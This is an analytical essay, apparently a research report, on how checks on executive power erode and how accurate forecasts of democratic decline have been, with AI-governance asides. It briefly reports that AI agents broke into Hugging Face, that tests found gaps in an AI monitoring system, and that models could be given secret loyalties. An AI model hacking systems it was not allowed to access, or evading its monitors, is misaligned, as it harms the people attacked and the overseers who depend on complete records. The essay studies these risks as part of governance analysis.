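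In 2025, two young staffers from the Department of Government Efficiency, Elon Musk's cost-cutting office, pasted descriptions of hundreds of humanities grants into ChatGPT and asked whether each one related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) recounts that the office adopted the answers and canceled more than 1,400 grants. ChatGPT flagged a documentary about the Colfax Massacre because the event had affected Black civil rights. A specialist asked to cancel that film's grant for that reason might have objected, or at least asked for the order in writing.

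In May 2026 a federal court found the cancellations unconstitutional. The government had argued that the chatbot merely provided context, but the court held that officials had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers, so the reasons were the government's own.

### Are AI systems easier to audit than people?

The grants case is also the best evidence for the main objection to Forethought's argument, that AI leaves records. The staffers' question and the chatbot's answers showed the discriminatory motive in plain words. Ascher calls such proof "extremely rare" in constitutional cases. Officials who had agreed on the same plan in person would have left much less evidence.

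But the proof came out only in a lawsuit, about a year after the cancellations. Kim Moon-sang's refusal took effect within the hour, and even a perfect log would have been too late to help the Assembly if it was read the next morning. Forethought proposes that AI systems alert independent bodies as soon as somebody asks for help with a coup. That would restore some of the speed of an official's refusal, provided the leader doesn't control where the alert goes.

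Logs can also miss things, as METR and Redwood Research found when they tested OpenAI's monitoring system. An independent overseer who gets the records therefore needs to test whether they are complete.

### Can AI be trained to follow the law?

Instead of relying on audits, a government could use AI systems that refuse illegal orders. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing AI agents to obey human laws. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that officials should verify that agents do so before giving them any government power, and that agents must obey the law "even when instructed not to." Under the proposal, an agent would have legal duties without the rights of a person. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, regards this idea as the proposal's central innovation.

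An AI system that refuses illegal orders could be more reliable than people. It would have no pension to lose, and every copy would refuse, whereas during the 2024 martial law attempt in Seoul some units held back and others broke windows to enter the National Assembly. Forethought supports the idea but notes several difficulties. Laws conflict, an agent may not have enough information to tell whether an order is illegal, and in a constitutional crisis the authorities themselves disagree about the law. Some dangerous acts, such as building a secret loyalty into a model, may not be illegal.

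The disagreement among authorities may be less of an obstacle than it looks. The officers in Seoul mostly asked specific questions, such as what a flight was for or which crime a search concerned, rather than trying to settle whether martial law was valid. An AI agent could require answers to such questions even if it couldn't judge a president's emergency powers, and a court could check afterwards whether it had done so.

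The larger weakness is that somebody has to keep training the systems to refuse. A leader who can choose the supplier can choose a system without those refusals, as the Pentagon has shown. A statute requiring law-following systems would make that harder, because the leader would have to publicly change or break the law to drop them.

### How capable would the systems have to be?

Forethought's coup scenarios assume AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons development, strategy and hacking. Forethought wrote in April 2025 that such AI was far beyond existing systems, though many researchers thought it plausible within five or ten years.

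That objection is weaker as of December 2026, especially for hacking, as OpenAI's agents showed by breaking into Hugging Face. But the paper's military coup scenarios mostly need large numbers of weapons that operate without soldiers, and no army is known to rely on them for much of its force.

Replacing officials who might refuse requires much less than replacing soldiers. The grant cancellations needed only a chatbot and two people willing to accept its answers. O'Keefe and colleagues define AI agents by their ability to do computer-based tasks as well as human experts, and AI has taken on this kind of work fastest. Several of the people who obstructed Yoon's plan had desk jobs, including the officer who approved flights and the lawyers who reviewed a search. A government could automate those posts years before it replaced any soldiers, and it would probably describe the change as a way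 to save time.

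## The order and timing of erosion in past cases

Most of the AI cases from 2025 and 2026 are still unresolved, but the outcomes of older democratic declines are known. Political scientists have used those older cases to study whether the checks on a leader fail in a regular order. If they do, someone who sees one check weaken can guess which will weaken next. The best evidence on how much time that leaves comes from individual countries.

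### Which checks fall first

Sato, Lundstedt and colleagues (2022), in *Institutional Order in Episodes of Autocratization*, studied the 69 completed autocratization episodes that began in democracies between 1900 and 2021. V-Dem scores each country's democracy from 0 to 1, and an episode is a decline of at least 0.10 that begins with a drop of at least 0.01 in one year. Democracy broke down in 62 of the episodes and survived in the other 7.

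The researchers compared 31 indicators, each on a scale from 0 to 4. Seven concern horizontal accountability, such as the independence of the high court. Another 13 concern diagonal accountability, such as censorship and the harassment of journalists, and 11 concern vertical accountability, such as whether elections are fair. To find the order, they used pairwise domination analysis, a method from evolutionary biology:

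1. If none of the 31 ratings changes from one year to the next, the two years count as a single "state." This keeps long quiet periods from swamping the years in which something happened.
2. For each of the 465 possible pairs of indicators, the researchers check which has the higher rating. One indicator dominates another if its rating is higher in more than half of the states.
3. An indicator's score is the number of indicators that dominate it minus the number that it dominates.
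4. Ratings mostly fall during an episode, so an indicator that usually sits below the others has probably fallen earlier. A high score therefore means an early fall.

On average, horizontal accountability (courts, legislatures and auditors) weakened first, followed by diagonal accountability (the press and civil society) and then vertical accountability (elections). The right to vote eroded last.

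Sato and colleagues had expected the press and civil society to fall first, an idea they took from the political scientist Juan Linz, whose 1978 book on democratic breakdown drew heavily on Europe between the world wars. In Linz's account, extremist movements frighten a government into restricting speech, and only then does power collect in the executive. Since 1994, the order has fit this account less well than it did before. Horizontal checks have fallen earlier and diagonal ones later, perhaps because today's leaders win office by election and move against the courts and the legislature as soon as they take office.

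In countries with long experience of democracy, the press, universities and civil society suffered earlier than in newer democracies, where courts and election rules were more exposed. Sato and colleagues think that leaders in old democracies start with easier targets because the formal institutions are strong. But 7 of the 25 episodes in old democracies are from countries that Germany invaded in the world wars, and an occupying army censors newspapers for reasons other than the strength of those institutions. The ten episodes since 1994 show the same pattern, but ten is a small sample.

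The finding most relevant to early warning concerns what separated the 62 breakdowns from the 7 survivals:

| Indicator | Score where democracy broke down | Score where it survived |
|---|---|---|
| Executive oversight | 23 | 9 |
| Legislature investigates in practice | 20 | 10 |
| Autonomy of the election board | 5 | −3 |
| Press and broadcasters criticize the government | −6 | 5 |
| Free and fair elections | −11 | 3 |
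| Right to vote | −24 | −23 |

Executive oversight means scrutiny by bodies other than the legislature, such as a national auditor, a prosecutor or an ombudsman. In the United States, that would include GAO and the inspectors general. Executive oversight fell early whether or not democracy later broke down. But where democracy did break down, executive oversight, the legislature's ability to investigate and the election board's autonomy all fell earlier relative to other checks than they did elsewhere. Sato and colleagues suggest that early damage to these three may warn of breakdown.

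### Why the order is weak evidence about the outcome

The two groups are much more alike than the table suggests. In a line fitted through all 31 pairs of scores, each extra point in the breakdown group went with an extra 0.88 of a point in the survival group, and the line explained 79 percent of the variation (adjusted R-squared). A leader who starts with the auditor is therefore behaving much like leaders whose countries stayed democratic. Sato and colleagues accept that outside factors may matter more than the order of erosion.

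The remaining differences depend on seven survivals, an odd mix that includes France in 1965 and Lesotho in 2015–2017. India's 1971–1975 episode also counts as a survival, although Indira Gandhi declared a state of emergency in 1975 and jailed political opponents. Reclassifying one or two such cases could change the result.

The breakdowns are also mixed, since they include military coups and foreign invasions. Laebens counted only elected leaders trying to concentrate power and found that democracy broke down in 7 of 22 concluded cases. The figure of 62 out of 69 is therefore far too high as an estimate of the danger posed by an elected leader.

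The method also has trouble distinguishing a check that fell early from one that was weak all along. Suppose experts rate press freedom at 4, then 3, then 2, while the legislature's power to investigate stays at 2 throughout. The press has the higher rating in two of the three states, so it dominates, and the method treats the legislature as having fallen first even though it never fell. This problem may affect the results, because the six indicators with the lowest average ratings are also the six with the highest scores in the breakdown group. Early falls would produce that match, but so would checks that were already weak when the episode began. Sato and colleagues compared starting ratings between historical periods, which doesn't show which explanation is right for individual indicators.

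The method also can't show how far ahead a warning would come, because it merges unchanged years and ignores the calendar. Niger's episode in 1996 lasted less than a year and Nicaragua's ran from 2006 to 2021, but the method would give them the same order if their checks weakened in the same sequence. The study also leaves out countries that had no episode, so it gives no false-alarm rate for a warning system.

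*Autocratic Counterfactuals* (van Lit, 2026) provides part of the missing comparison by matching 50 episodes of decline under elected leaders with similar countries where no decline began. In 21 comparisons, each isolating one feature, no single formal institution measurably prevented an episode from starting, but lower ideological polarization did. The study covers conditions before a decline, so it can't show which early steps are false alarms. It suggests that a court that is strong on paper offers little reassurance by itself.

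*How Autocratization Unfolds* (Sato, Lundstedt and colleagues, 2025), a newer version of the Sato study, covers 63 episodes up to 2022 and finds the same order. It describes the sequence as "remarkably similar" in the democracies that failed and those that survived. None of the three main findings in the abstract is about an early decline that predicts breakdown.

### Courts first or journalists first?

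Researchers who counted events instead of comparing yearly ratings found a different order. Friesen and Riedl (2025), in *Effective Strategies to Resist Democratic Backsliding*, recorded 1,170 attacks on democracy in 14 countries, each dated to the month. About two-thirds targeted the press, civil society, civil liberties or opposition parties. Riedl (2025), in *Resisting democratic backsliding*, uses data extended to 28 cases since 2000 and concludes that these targets usually come first, and courts and legislatures later.

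The disagreement may come partly from what each side measures. Attacks on journalists tend to be frequent and narrow, such as a lawsuit against one newspaper, while attacks on institutions are rarer and affect the whole system. Ten lawsuits in a year add ten events to Friesen and Riedl's count but may barely change an expert's rating of the national press, whereas a law that lets the governing party pick all the judges adds one event and immediately changes the rating of the courts. The two teams do agree about harassment of journalists, which has one of the highest scores in Sato's breakdown group, nearly level with executive oversight. Diagonal accountability erodes later on average because other parts of it, such as the range of views in the media, last much longer.

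There may also be no single order. Wunsch and Blanchard (2022), in *Patterns of democratic backsliding in third-wave democracies*, analyzed sequences in V-Dem data for countries that became democracies in recent decades and sorted them into several types of trajectory.

For AI, the safest conclusion is that national elections usually suffer late, so an observer who waits for trouble with them before worrying about auditors or the press will probably be too late. The American pattern since 2025 is consistent with this. The president fired inspectors general in the first week of his term, and V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) describes a rapid concentration of power in the presidency but finds elections "largely unaffected" for now.

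### Hungary and Poland by the month

Viktor Orbán's party and its ally won two-thirds of the seats in Hungary's parliament in April 2010, enough to change the constitution without the opposition. Friesen and Riedl found that attacks on Hungarian democracy came fastest in Orbán's first term and then declined. The most important target was the Constitutional Court, which could strike down laws. It weakened in stages:

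- **July 2010.** Parliament changed the nomination of judges. Until then, most of the parties in parliament had to agree on a candidate, but now the governing parties could choose alone.
- **November 2010.** Weeks after the court struck down a retroactive tax, parliament took away most of its power to review budget and tax laws.
- **September 2011.** The court grew from 11 judges to 15, and five new judges picked by the governing parties took their seats.
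- **March 2013.** A constitutional amendment barred the court from judging the content of later amendments.
- **April 2013.** Judges whom the governing parties had chosen alone became a majority, with eight of the 15 seats.

The court lost part of its power after four months and its independent majority after 33 months. In between, it could still resist, and in July 2012 it struck down a law that had forced more than 200 older judges to retire.

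Two of the three warning signs in Sato's table also appeared within months. In the summer of 2010, a former legislator from Orbán's party became head of the national audit office for 12 years, and parliament replaced the members of the election commission, whose terms ran until 2014. In V-Dem's data, Hungary stops being classed as a democracy in about 2018, so those signs came roughly eight years earlier. But the Hungarian case can't be used to test the theory that such signs matter, because scholars developed much of that theory by studying Hungary. Laebens adds that famous cases like this one may make experts quicker to lower the ratings of similar countries.

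A smaller Hungarian case is closer to AI oversight. In July 2011 parliament passed a law replacing the data protection commissioner, András Jóri, with a new authority. Parliament had elected Jóri, but the prime minister nominates the authority's head. Jóri lost his post less than six months later, with more than two years of his term left. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in April 2014 that this had broken EU law, but Jóri did not return. The new authority was responsible for data protection when Hungary allowed police to use facial recognition at banned marches in 2025.

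Poland's Law and Justice party won a narrow majority in October 2015, too small to amend the constitution. On November 25 it annulled the previous parliament's choice of five judges for the Constitutional Tribunal, and a week later it elected five of its own. The party had some grounds for this, because the tribunal itself ruled that the old parliament had no right to fill two of the five seats. But the president never swore in the three judges whose election the tribunal upheld. The next spring the government refused to publish a ruling against its new law on the tribunal. In December 2016, about 13 months after the annulment, a judge elected by the new majority became the tribunal's president, and the tribunal rarely obstructed the government after that.

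Orbán's two-thirds majority made each step of the takeover of the court lawful, though the takeover was no faster than Poland's. The Polish government had to break rules in public, which gave other courts grounds to rule against it. When the government forced Supreme Court judges into early retirement in 2018, the EU's Court of Justice ordered it to restore them, and it complied. Friesen and Riedl's data fit this contrast. Courts resisted 27 percent of attacks when the ruling party lacked a legislative majority, 14 percent when it had one and 5 percent when it had a supermajority.

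### Greece's spyware and the overseer of wiretaps

Greece's constitution provides for an independent authority, ADAE, to protect the privacy of communications. It inspects phone companies and the intelligence service. Until 2021 it could also tell people that the state had tapped their phones, once telling them no longer endangered the investigation. In August 2020 the financial journalist Thanasis Koukakis asked ADAE whether his phone had been tapped.

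On March 31, 2021, parliament banned such notices in national security cases, including past ones, through an amendment to a pandemic bill. That July, the authority told Koukakis only that it had found no breach of the law. The intelligence service had tapped his phone in 2020, and in July 2021 the phone was infected with Predator, a commercial spyware program that can read almost everything on a phone.

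The affair became a national scandal in the summer of 2022, after the opposition leader Nikos Androulakis reported an attempt to infect his phone with Predator spyware. The intelligence service had also been tapping his phone. Its director and a senior aide to Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis resigned. Mitsotakis had put the service under his own office in July 2019. The government called the tap on Androulakis lawful but wrong, and it denied using Predator. In 2024 a Supreme Court prosecutor found no evidence that state agencies had used the spyware.

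The authority kept investigating, but in January 2023 the country's chief prosecutor advised that it could not search phone companies' records to tell people whether they were targets. In September 2023, while the authority was considering a fine against the intelligence service, a parliamentary committee replaced several of the authority's members. Opposition parties said the vote fell short of the required three-fifths majority.

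The authority's president, Christos Rammos, gave a specific public warning about the amendment within days, 30 months before the authority's membership changed. Few people paid attention, because the ban looked technical and the spyware was still secret. The Council of State, Greece's highest administrative court, ruled the ban unconstitutional in April 2024, three years after parliament passed it.

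### US surveillance outside the intelligence court

In 1978 Congress created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, whose judges must approve national security wiretaps inside the United States. Congress acted after investigations showed that presidents of both parties had spied on American citizens.

On October 4, 2001, three weeks after the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush secretly authorized the National Security Agency to intercept some international calls and emails of people in the United States without approval from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. His administration argued that Congress had implicitly permitted this when it authorized force against those responsible for the attacks, that the president had the power anyway as commander in chief, and that the court's procedures were too slow. The court kept its judges, budget and legal powers. Its presiding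 judge learned of the program in January 2002, but the other judges did not learn of it for years.

Officials inside the government raised the first effective objection. In March 2004 the acting attorney general, James Comey, refused to certify that the program was legal. Bush renewed it without the certification, then changed parts of it after Comey and the FBI's director prepared to resign. The public learned about the program from The New York Times in December 2005, 50 months after it began. The newspaper had held the story for about a year at the White House's request.

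In January 2007 the administration put the surveillance under the court's authority. A 2008 law then let the court approve general procedures for targeting foreigners abroad, rather than each individual target, even when those foreigners were communicating with Americans. The law also gave immunity from lawsuits to the phone companies that had cooperated. The court had regained oversight, but its check on these communications was weaker than before.

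Neither Greece nor the United States is among Sato's 69 episodes. A leader can defeat one overseer in a dispute over one technology while the country's overall score barely changes, so national scores are an unreliable way to detect erosion in AI oversight.

### How long each check lasted

| Check | First step against it | Main loss | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary's Constitutional Court | July 2010 | April 2013, independent majority | 33 months |
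| Hungary's data protection commissioner | July 2011 | End of 2011, office abolished | Under 6 months |
| Poland's Constitutional Tribunal | November 2015 | December 2016, control of the presidency | 13 months |
| Greece's communications authority | March 2021 | September 2023, members replaced | 30 months |
| US intelligence court | October 2001 | Same day, in secret | None |

These figures depend on where the count starts. If the first step was Mitsotakis's takeover of the intelligence service, erosion in Greece took 50 months, but nobody could have known in 2019 that the takeover would lead to a fight with the privacy authority. In all five cases the check failed or leaders got around it, so the cases show how long successful erosion takes but not how often attempts succeed.

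The larger bodies with constitutional protection lasted longest. The data protection commissioner, a single official whose post rested on an ordinary law, was out of office within half a year. Secret surveillance came without warning. Most AI overseers resemble the commissioner more than a constitutional court. CAISSI, which has even less protection, lost its director and most of its public reporting within about two months.

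A democracy takes longer to fail than any one check on its leader's power. Laebens thinks a leader usually needs at least two terms to dominate a country's institutions. *Pathways of Democratic Backsliding, Resistance, and (Partial) Recoveries*, by Riedl, McCoy and colleagues, places the turning point at around a decade. It adds that there are more ways to defend democracy early on, when regime uncertainty is also greater.

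### Four pathways, and where the AI cases fit

Riedl and colleagues drew on 15 case studies to describe four pathways that leaders take:

- **Legislative capture.** A leader with a disciplined majority passes laws that weaken the courts, agencies and press. This is the most common pathway, and it includes Hungary, Poland, Turkey and India.
- **Plebiscitary override.** A popular leader without a majority uses referendums to get around the legislature, as Hugo Chávez did in Venezuela and Rafael Correa in Ecuador.
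- **Executive power grab.** A leader acts alone. The extreme form is a self-coup, such as the one in Tunisia in 2021, when President Kais Saied closed parliament. A gradual form relies on loyal appointees, decrees and control over independent agencies.
- **Elite collusion.** Parties or factions share offices and protect each other from scrutiny, as in Guatemala and Indonesia. This weakens democracy without necessarily putting one person in charge.

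The Hungarian facial recognition law is an example of legislative capture, since parliament passed it a day after its introduction. The Greek amendment is another example. It changed wiretapping rules through a pandemic bill, where few legislators would look for such a change. Turkey's 2010 referendum also put a contested change inside a larger package.

The US cases fit the gradual power grab best. Its usual tools are decrees and appointments, and most of the steps against AI overseers have been executive orders, dismissals and instructions to agencies. Riedl and colleagues say that leaders generally choose this pathway when they can't get what they want from the legislature. This fits the fight over state AI laws, where Trump turned to an executive order after the Senate rejected a ban on enforcing them. It fits appointments poorly, because a friendly Senate majority has been confirming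 his nominees. The label is also contentious, because people who agree with the majority in *Slaughter* would not call dismissing commissioners a power grab.

Knowing which pathway a leader is following is useful mainly because it shows where to look next. After legislative capture, the courts are usually targeted next. During a gradual power grab, the legislature and the courts may both still be working, so the signs to watch for are leaders ignoring rulings and refusing to hand over documents. In Tunisia, judges protested against Saied, who disregarded their rulings, and no other body could enforce them. A leader whose power grab succeeds may then change the election rules and win a compliant legislature, combining two pathways. This makes the Federal Election Commission worth watching in the United States, because *Slaughter* has left its independence in doubt and election boards are among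 Sato's three warning signs.

The framework was designed for states and fits companies only loosely. Altman's 2023 return to OpenAI somewhat resembles plebiscitary override, because staff support helped reinstate him after the board dismissed him. But he didn't call a vote, and a company's employees are very different from a country's voters.

Elite collusion could become the more relevant pathway if heads of government and AI companies began shielding each other. The committee planned under the companies' accord with Trump will be an early test of this, because if the signatories controlled its membership, they would control scrutiny of both the government and the companies. The Pentagon's long fight with Anthropic is evidence that no such bargain covers the whole industry.

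## How often the warnings are right

Forecasters' records are a fairer test of whether anyone can predict erosion than studies of past declines, which work backward from a known outcome. The best-documented forecasts concern whole countries or American politics in general, not AI.

### Forecasting which countries will fall

In 2019 the V-Dem Institute began publishing forecasts of which countries would become less democratic. Morgan, Beger and Glynn (2019), in *Varieties of Forecasts*, estimated the risk of an "adverse regime transition" within two years for each of 169 countries. V-Dem sorts countries into liberal democracies, electoral democracies, electoral autocracies and closed autocracies, and an adverse transition is a drop to a lower class. A liberal democracy can drop a class while its elections stay fair, because an electoral democracy also holds free elections but has weaker checks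 on its government.

The forecasts combined several statistical models, which used V-Dem's ratings and several outside datasets. The base rate was roughly 4 percent over any two-year period, or about seven drops among 169 countries. This is the same rate as in the example of the auditor's budget.

Morgan and colleagues report "good accuracy" in test forecasts. Accuracy can be misleading for rare events, because someone who always predicted that no country would drop would be right about 96 percent of the time without ever giving a warning. A useful model has to give its highest scores to the countries that do drop. Even then, the scores are easy to misread. If a model gives ten countries a 20 percent risk and its scores are reliable, those countries face five times the usual risk, but about eight of them will still be in the same class two years later.

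Democracy Without Borders reports V-Dem's caution that classifications are less certain for countries close to a threshold. A small decline can move one country into a lower class, while a larger decline may leave another country's class unchanged.

The first forecasts covered 2019 and 2020, according to the University of Gothenburg's *The V-Forecast Project*. That was too late to test them on Hungary, which V-Dem had stopped classing as a democracy in about 2018, and the 2019 paper already cites Hungary and Poland as examples of decline. A later edition, on the V-Dem Institute's *V-Forecast* page, covered 2022 and 2023. Both periods ended before South Korea's martial law in December 2024 and the United States' drop from liberal to electoral democracy in 2025, so these two editions can't show whether the method would have flagged either country in time.

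Poland's democracy declined after 2015, but voters replaced the government in 2023, and the V-Dem Institute now counts Poland among five recovering countries that turned around before democracy broke down. A warning of breakdown made in 2016 would technically count as a false alarm, though the danger was real and such warnings may have helped avert it. A record of warnings therefore has to include what people did in response, or warnings that worked will be counted as mistakes.

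To look for warning signs, Jarrett Bell and Sam Greenberg, writing in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, compared the 2013 scores of countries whose Freedom House classification had worsened by 2024 with those of countries whose classification hadn't. Weak rule of law and restricted debate were associated with later decline among both "Free" and "Partly Free" countries. Among "Free" countries, low economic opportunity was the strongest signal. Election scores were relatively weak signals. But Bell and Greenberg already knew which countries had declined when they chose these signals, and they did not test them on new cases. With five scores and a modest number of countries, some differences would appear by chance.

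Newer tools are designed to give more detailed forecasts. V-Dem's Democratic Space Barometer forecasts large changes in six areas of governance, and Djuve's *Forecasting Regime Breakdown* presents models that give monthly forecasts. Monthly updates would suit oversight better, since a leader can disable an overseer in well under two years.

### How accurate experts' predictions have been

Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists, has surveyed colleagues at American universities since 2017. Some of its surveys ask for the probability of specific events, such as political violence after an election that kills more than ten people. *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events* (Little, 2024) checked the forecasts for 69 events that would have been bad for democracy and whose outcomes were clear, with an average of 254 forecasts for each event.

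The experts were far too pessimistic. They gave bad events an average probability of 45 percent, but only 22 percent of them happened. In the October 2024 survey, the average probability was 44 percent and 11 percent happened. When an individual expert was more than 90 percent sure that a bad event would happen, it happened 61 percent of the time.

The experts did much better as a group. Little took the median forecast for each event, the one in the middle when all the answers are in order:

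| Median forecast | Events | Happened |
|---|---|---|
| Below 50 percent | 40 | 1 |
| 50 to 75 percent | 13 | About 1 |
| Above 75 percent | 16 | 13 |

Little reports the first and last rows, and the middle one follows by subtraction. Alarms raised whenever the median forecast passed 50 percent would have been right about half the time. Waiting for 75 percent would have made them right 81 percent of the time and missed only one more event. Near-agreement among experts that something bad will happen is therefore a good warning, but forecasts of 60 percent have mostly been false alarms.

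Two of the three misses in the last row were predictions about what Trump would say during the voting and counting in 2024, an election he won. The forecasters may have understood him well but been wrong about the circumstances.

Little also scored the forecasts by mean squared error, the average squared gap between each forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. Individual experts scored 0.20, only slightly better than that. The median forecast scored 0.17, or 0.10 after a statistical correction for pessimism. Little appears to have fitted the correction to the same 69 events, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new ones. The events are also related to each other, so they provide less evidence than 69 independent events would.

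Specialists in American politics made the best predictions, but even they overstated the danger by almost 20 percentage points. The experts with the lowest opinion of US democracy had the worst record, barely better than guessing. This is a problem for early warning because they are also the most likely to raise an alarm.

Amateurs and professional forecasters can also compete for prizes on these questions in the *U.S. Democracy Threat Index* (2025), a tournament on the forecasting website Metaculus. It has 39 questions about specific events and uses data from 2021 to 2024 to supply base rates. By August 2026, 11 of the 37 events still in the tournament for 2025 and 2026 had happened, according to Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026). Four of these had happened before the tournament began. The other seven included the five events that forecasters had rated most likely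 and two that they had given chances of 13 percent and 7 percent.

Those two missed events had already taken place. The Department of Homeland Security had given a contract worth more than $100 million, without competition, to a company that had donated $1 million to a group linked to Trump. A former vice admiral had filed to run for Congress less than six months after leaving active duty. Both facts were public, but most forecasters had not noticed them. AI forecasting systems had, and their explanations led Metaculus to record both events. The same systems also produced false alarms. One, Preseen, gave a 98 percent probability that some state had lost its law against lawsuits meant to silence critics, while the human forecasters gave 3 percent. Bright Line Watch did not find the evidence sufficient.

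The July 2026 survey also separated the chance of an attempt from the chance that it succeeds. If the Justice Department announced an investigation or prosecution of a leading Democrat in 2027 or 2028, experts estimated a 79 percent chance of charges in the first such case but only a 7 percent chance of a conviction by the end of 2030. The question closest to oversight was whether the president or another official would tell federal law enforcement not to enforce a court order in 2027 or 2028. Metaculus forecasters put the chance at 45 percent. Estimates from the AI systems and the experts, after correction for pessimism, ranged from 11 to 24 percent. If an official did this, the experts estimated a 43 percent chance that the order would still not have been carried out by January 2029.

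### Do expert ratings exaggerate the decline?

If experts are too gloomy when they predict, they may also be too gloomy when they rate countries, and V-Dem's forecasts depend on such ratings. Little and Anne Meng of the University of Virginia had already raised this possibility in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), where they examined whether the worldwide decline in V-Dem's and Freedom House's scores also appears in facts that people can count.

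Their test for an objective fact is whether qualified experts with the same information would agree on it. A winner's share of the vote passes. Whether an election was "free and fair" does not. They assembled such facts for as many countries as possible, mostly from 1980 to 2021, and found little sign of a global decline over the last decade of that period:

- Ruling parties and individual leaders lost office at a fairly constant rate from the late 1990s on.
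- Winners' shares of votes and legislative seats, if anything, shrank.
- Constitutional limits on executives held steady or grew slightly after the Cold War.
- Leaders did not evade term limits more often.
- More journalists went to prison from the early 2000s on, but fewer died for doing their job.

Little and Meng offer two explanations. Leaders may have switched to subtler methods that such counts miss, or experts may have become harsher judges. V-Dem typically asks five to ten people to rate each item, and their answers commonly differ by nearly a point on a four-point scale. V-Dem's statistical model corrects for raters who are always strict or always lenient, but it assumes that their standards don't change over time. If years of alarming news made every rater a little stricter, the model would show a decline even if conditions had stayed the same.

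The central question in the dispute is whether experts have become more pessimistic. Little and Meng's explanation works only if they have, because constant pessimism would lower every score equally without changing the trend. Little's study of predictions shows that American experts are pessimistic, and that the average expert rates US democracy about 5 points lower on a 100-point scale than colleagues whose forecasts are unbiased. It can't show whether the pessimism has grown, because the questions changed from survey to survey. In *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion*, Bergeron-Boutin, Carey and colleagues searched 19 waves of Bright Line Watch surveys for the bias that Little and Meng suspect and found no sign of it.

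*Global Trends and Expert Perceptions* (Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment testing whether pessimism about the world makes V-Dem's own raters more pessimistic about their own countries. Of the 334 raters who took part, 88 percent believed that democracy had declined worldwide over the past decade. The researchers asked about half of them about the world first and their own country second, and reversed the order for the rest. On a scale from 0 (substantial decline) to 1 (substantial improvement), raters asked about the world first gave their own country an average of 0.31, compared with 0.35 for the others, a difference that could easily be chance. As a check, the researchers also asked whether restaurants in the rater's country had improved. The question about the world did lower those answers, from 0.71 to 0.63.

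The result suggests that a passing mood affects experts less when they rate their own subject than when they rate restaurants. It is weaker evidence that their standards haven't slowly changed, because reordering two questions can't remove the influence of ten years of news, and only about a fifth of V-Dem's raters took part. V-Dem was also defending its own data in this experiment, although the researchers registered their main analyses in advance and Little and Meng commented on the design.

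*Measuring Backsliding with Observables* gives Little and Meng some support. Researchers trained a machine learning model to predict each country's democracy score from countable facts, mostly about elections. They used scores from before 2000, when worry about backsliding is unlikely to have influenced raters. The model's predictions for later years showed no change or at most a modest decline in the world's average level of democracy, and Freedom House's ratings departed most from those predictions. Gorokhovskaia (2024), in *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure*, replies for Freedom House and disputes the suggestion that an American media echo chamber explains the difference.

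The dispute was still open in late 2025, when the philosopher Sharon Crasnow used it to examine what objectivity means in *Objectivity of Measurement in Political Science*. The dispute matters more for the world average than for single countries. Little and Meng themselves believe that Hungary and Venezuela have backslid. Bright Line Watch's experts lowered their average rating of the United States by 14 points between November 2024 and April 2025. Even if the 5-point effect of pessimism had arisen entirely in those five months, it would explain only about a third of the fall.

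### False alarms and missed erosion

The Democratic Erosion Consortium's *A Guide to Measuring Democratic Erosion* (2025) describes a trade-off between subjective measures, which risk bias, and objective ones, which can miss erosion that is hard to measure. For example, American democracy looks healthy by Little and Meng's most important measure, whether incumbents lose, because the president's party lost the White House in 2024 and both chambers of Congress in 2026. Between those elections, however, the president dismissed inspectors general and left many of their posts empty.

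Ratings have the opposite weakness. Dartmouth's *Legal Experts Say Rule of Law Has Hit a 10-Year Low* (2026) reports that 80 percent of the federal judges, lawyers and law professors surveyed said federal officials often fail to comply with court orders. The Associated Press counted violations in about one in eight of the lawsuits where courts had blocked the administration. Two people who agree on every fact could still disagree about whether that is "often", depending on what they expected beforehand.

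Countable facts that aren't about elections, such as vacant inspectors' posts, months without a quorum and late reports, are also objective by Little and Meng's test, and they can change long before an election does. But they show whether a post is filled, not whether the person in it is independent. Appointing a loyalist as inspector would reduce the number of vacancies, and CAISI's narrower reports of July 2026 would still count as reports. Counts are therefore better at showing that an overseer has stopped working than that it has started to go easy on the leader.

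### How experts rate the checks on the US president

V-Dem's 2026 report records the largest one-year fall in its index of liberal democracy for the United States since its data begin in 1789. The checks on the president account for much of it:

| Measure | Scale | Before the decline | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal democracy index | 0 to 1 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| Legislative constraints on the executive | 0 to 1 | 0.86 | 0.61 |
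| Judicial constraints on the executive | 0 to 1 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Legislature investigates in practice | 0 to 4 | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| Executive oversight | 0 to 4 | 3.2 | 1.4 |

The last two rows show two of the three indicators whose early decline Sato and colleagues tentatively linked to democratic breakdown. No other country's executive oversight rating fell as far. The third indicator, the election board's autonomy, is not yet very informative because V-Dem rates elections only in election years, so the 2025 scores for American elections describe the 2024 vote.

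The V-Dem Institute calls the speed of the decline unprecedented in modern history, and calculates that Orbán needed more than four years to do comparable damage in Hungary. The legislative rating fell four times as far as the judicial one, which fits a real difference in how the two branches behaved. Courts blocked many of the administration's actions in 2025, while Congress did little to stop any. Experts' distrust of the president could also cause a fast fall in their ratings, but it should have lowered both ratings about equally.

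Pew Research Center (2026) reports that three separate evaluations of American democracy showed notable declines in 2025. These evaluations are not fully independent, because experts who read the same news may make the same mistakes.

Bright Line Watch surveys experts more often and has found some recovery. On its 100-point scale, the experts rated American democracy at 67 in November 2024, 55 in February 2025 and 53 in April 2025. By July 2026 the rating had risen to 60, close to their recent ratings of Mexico (60) and Poland (63) and far below Canada's 88. Asked to describe the system, 55 percent of the experts chose free elections with only moderate checks on those in power, 41 percent chose tilted elections with weak checks, and only 3 percent saw strong checks.

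Republicans and Democrats gave fairly similar answers to this question. Among Republicans, 38 percent chose free elections with moderate checks and 32 percent chose tilted elections with weak ones. Among Democrats, the figures were 41 and 32 percent. The parties differed mainly at the extremes, where 21 percent of Republicans and 11 percent of Democrats saw strong checks.

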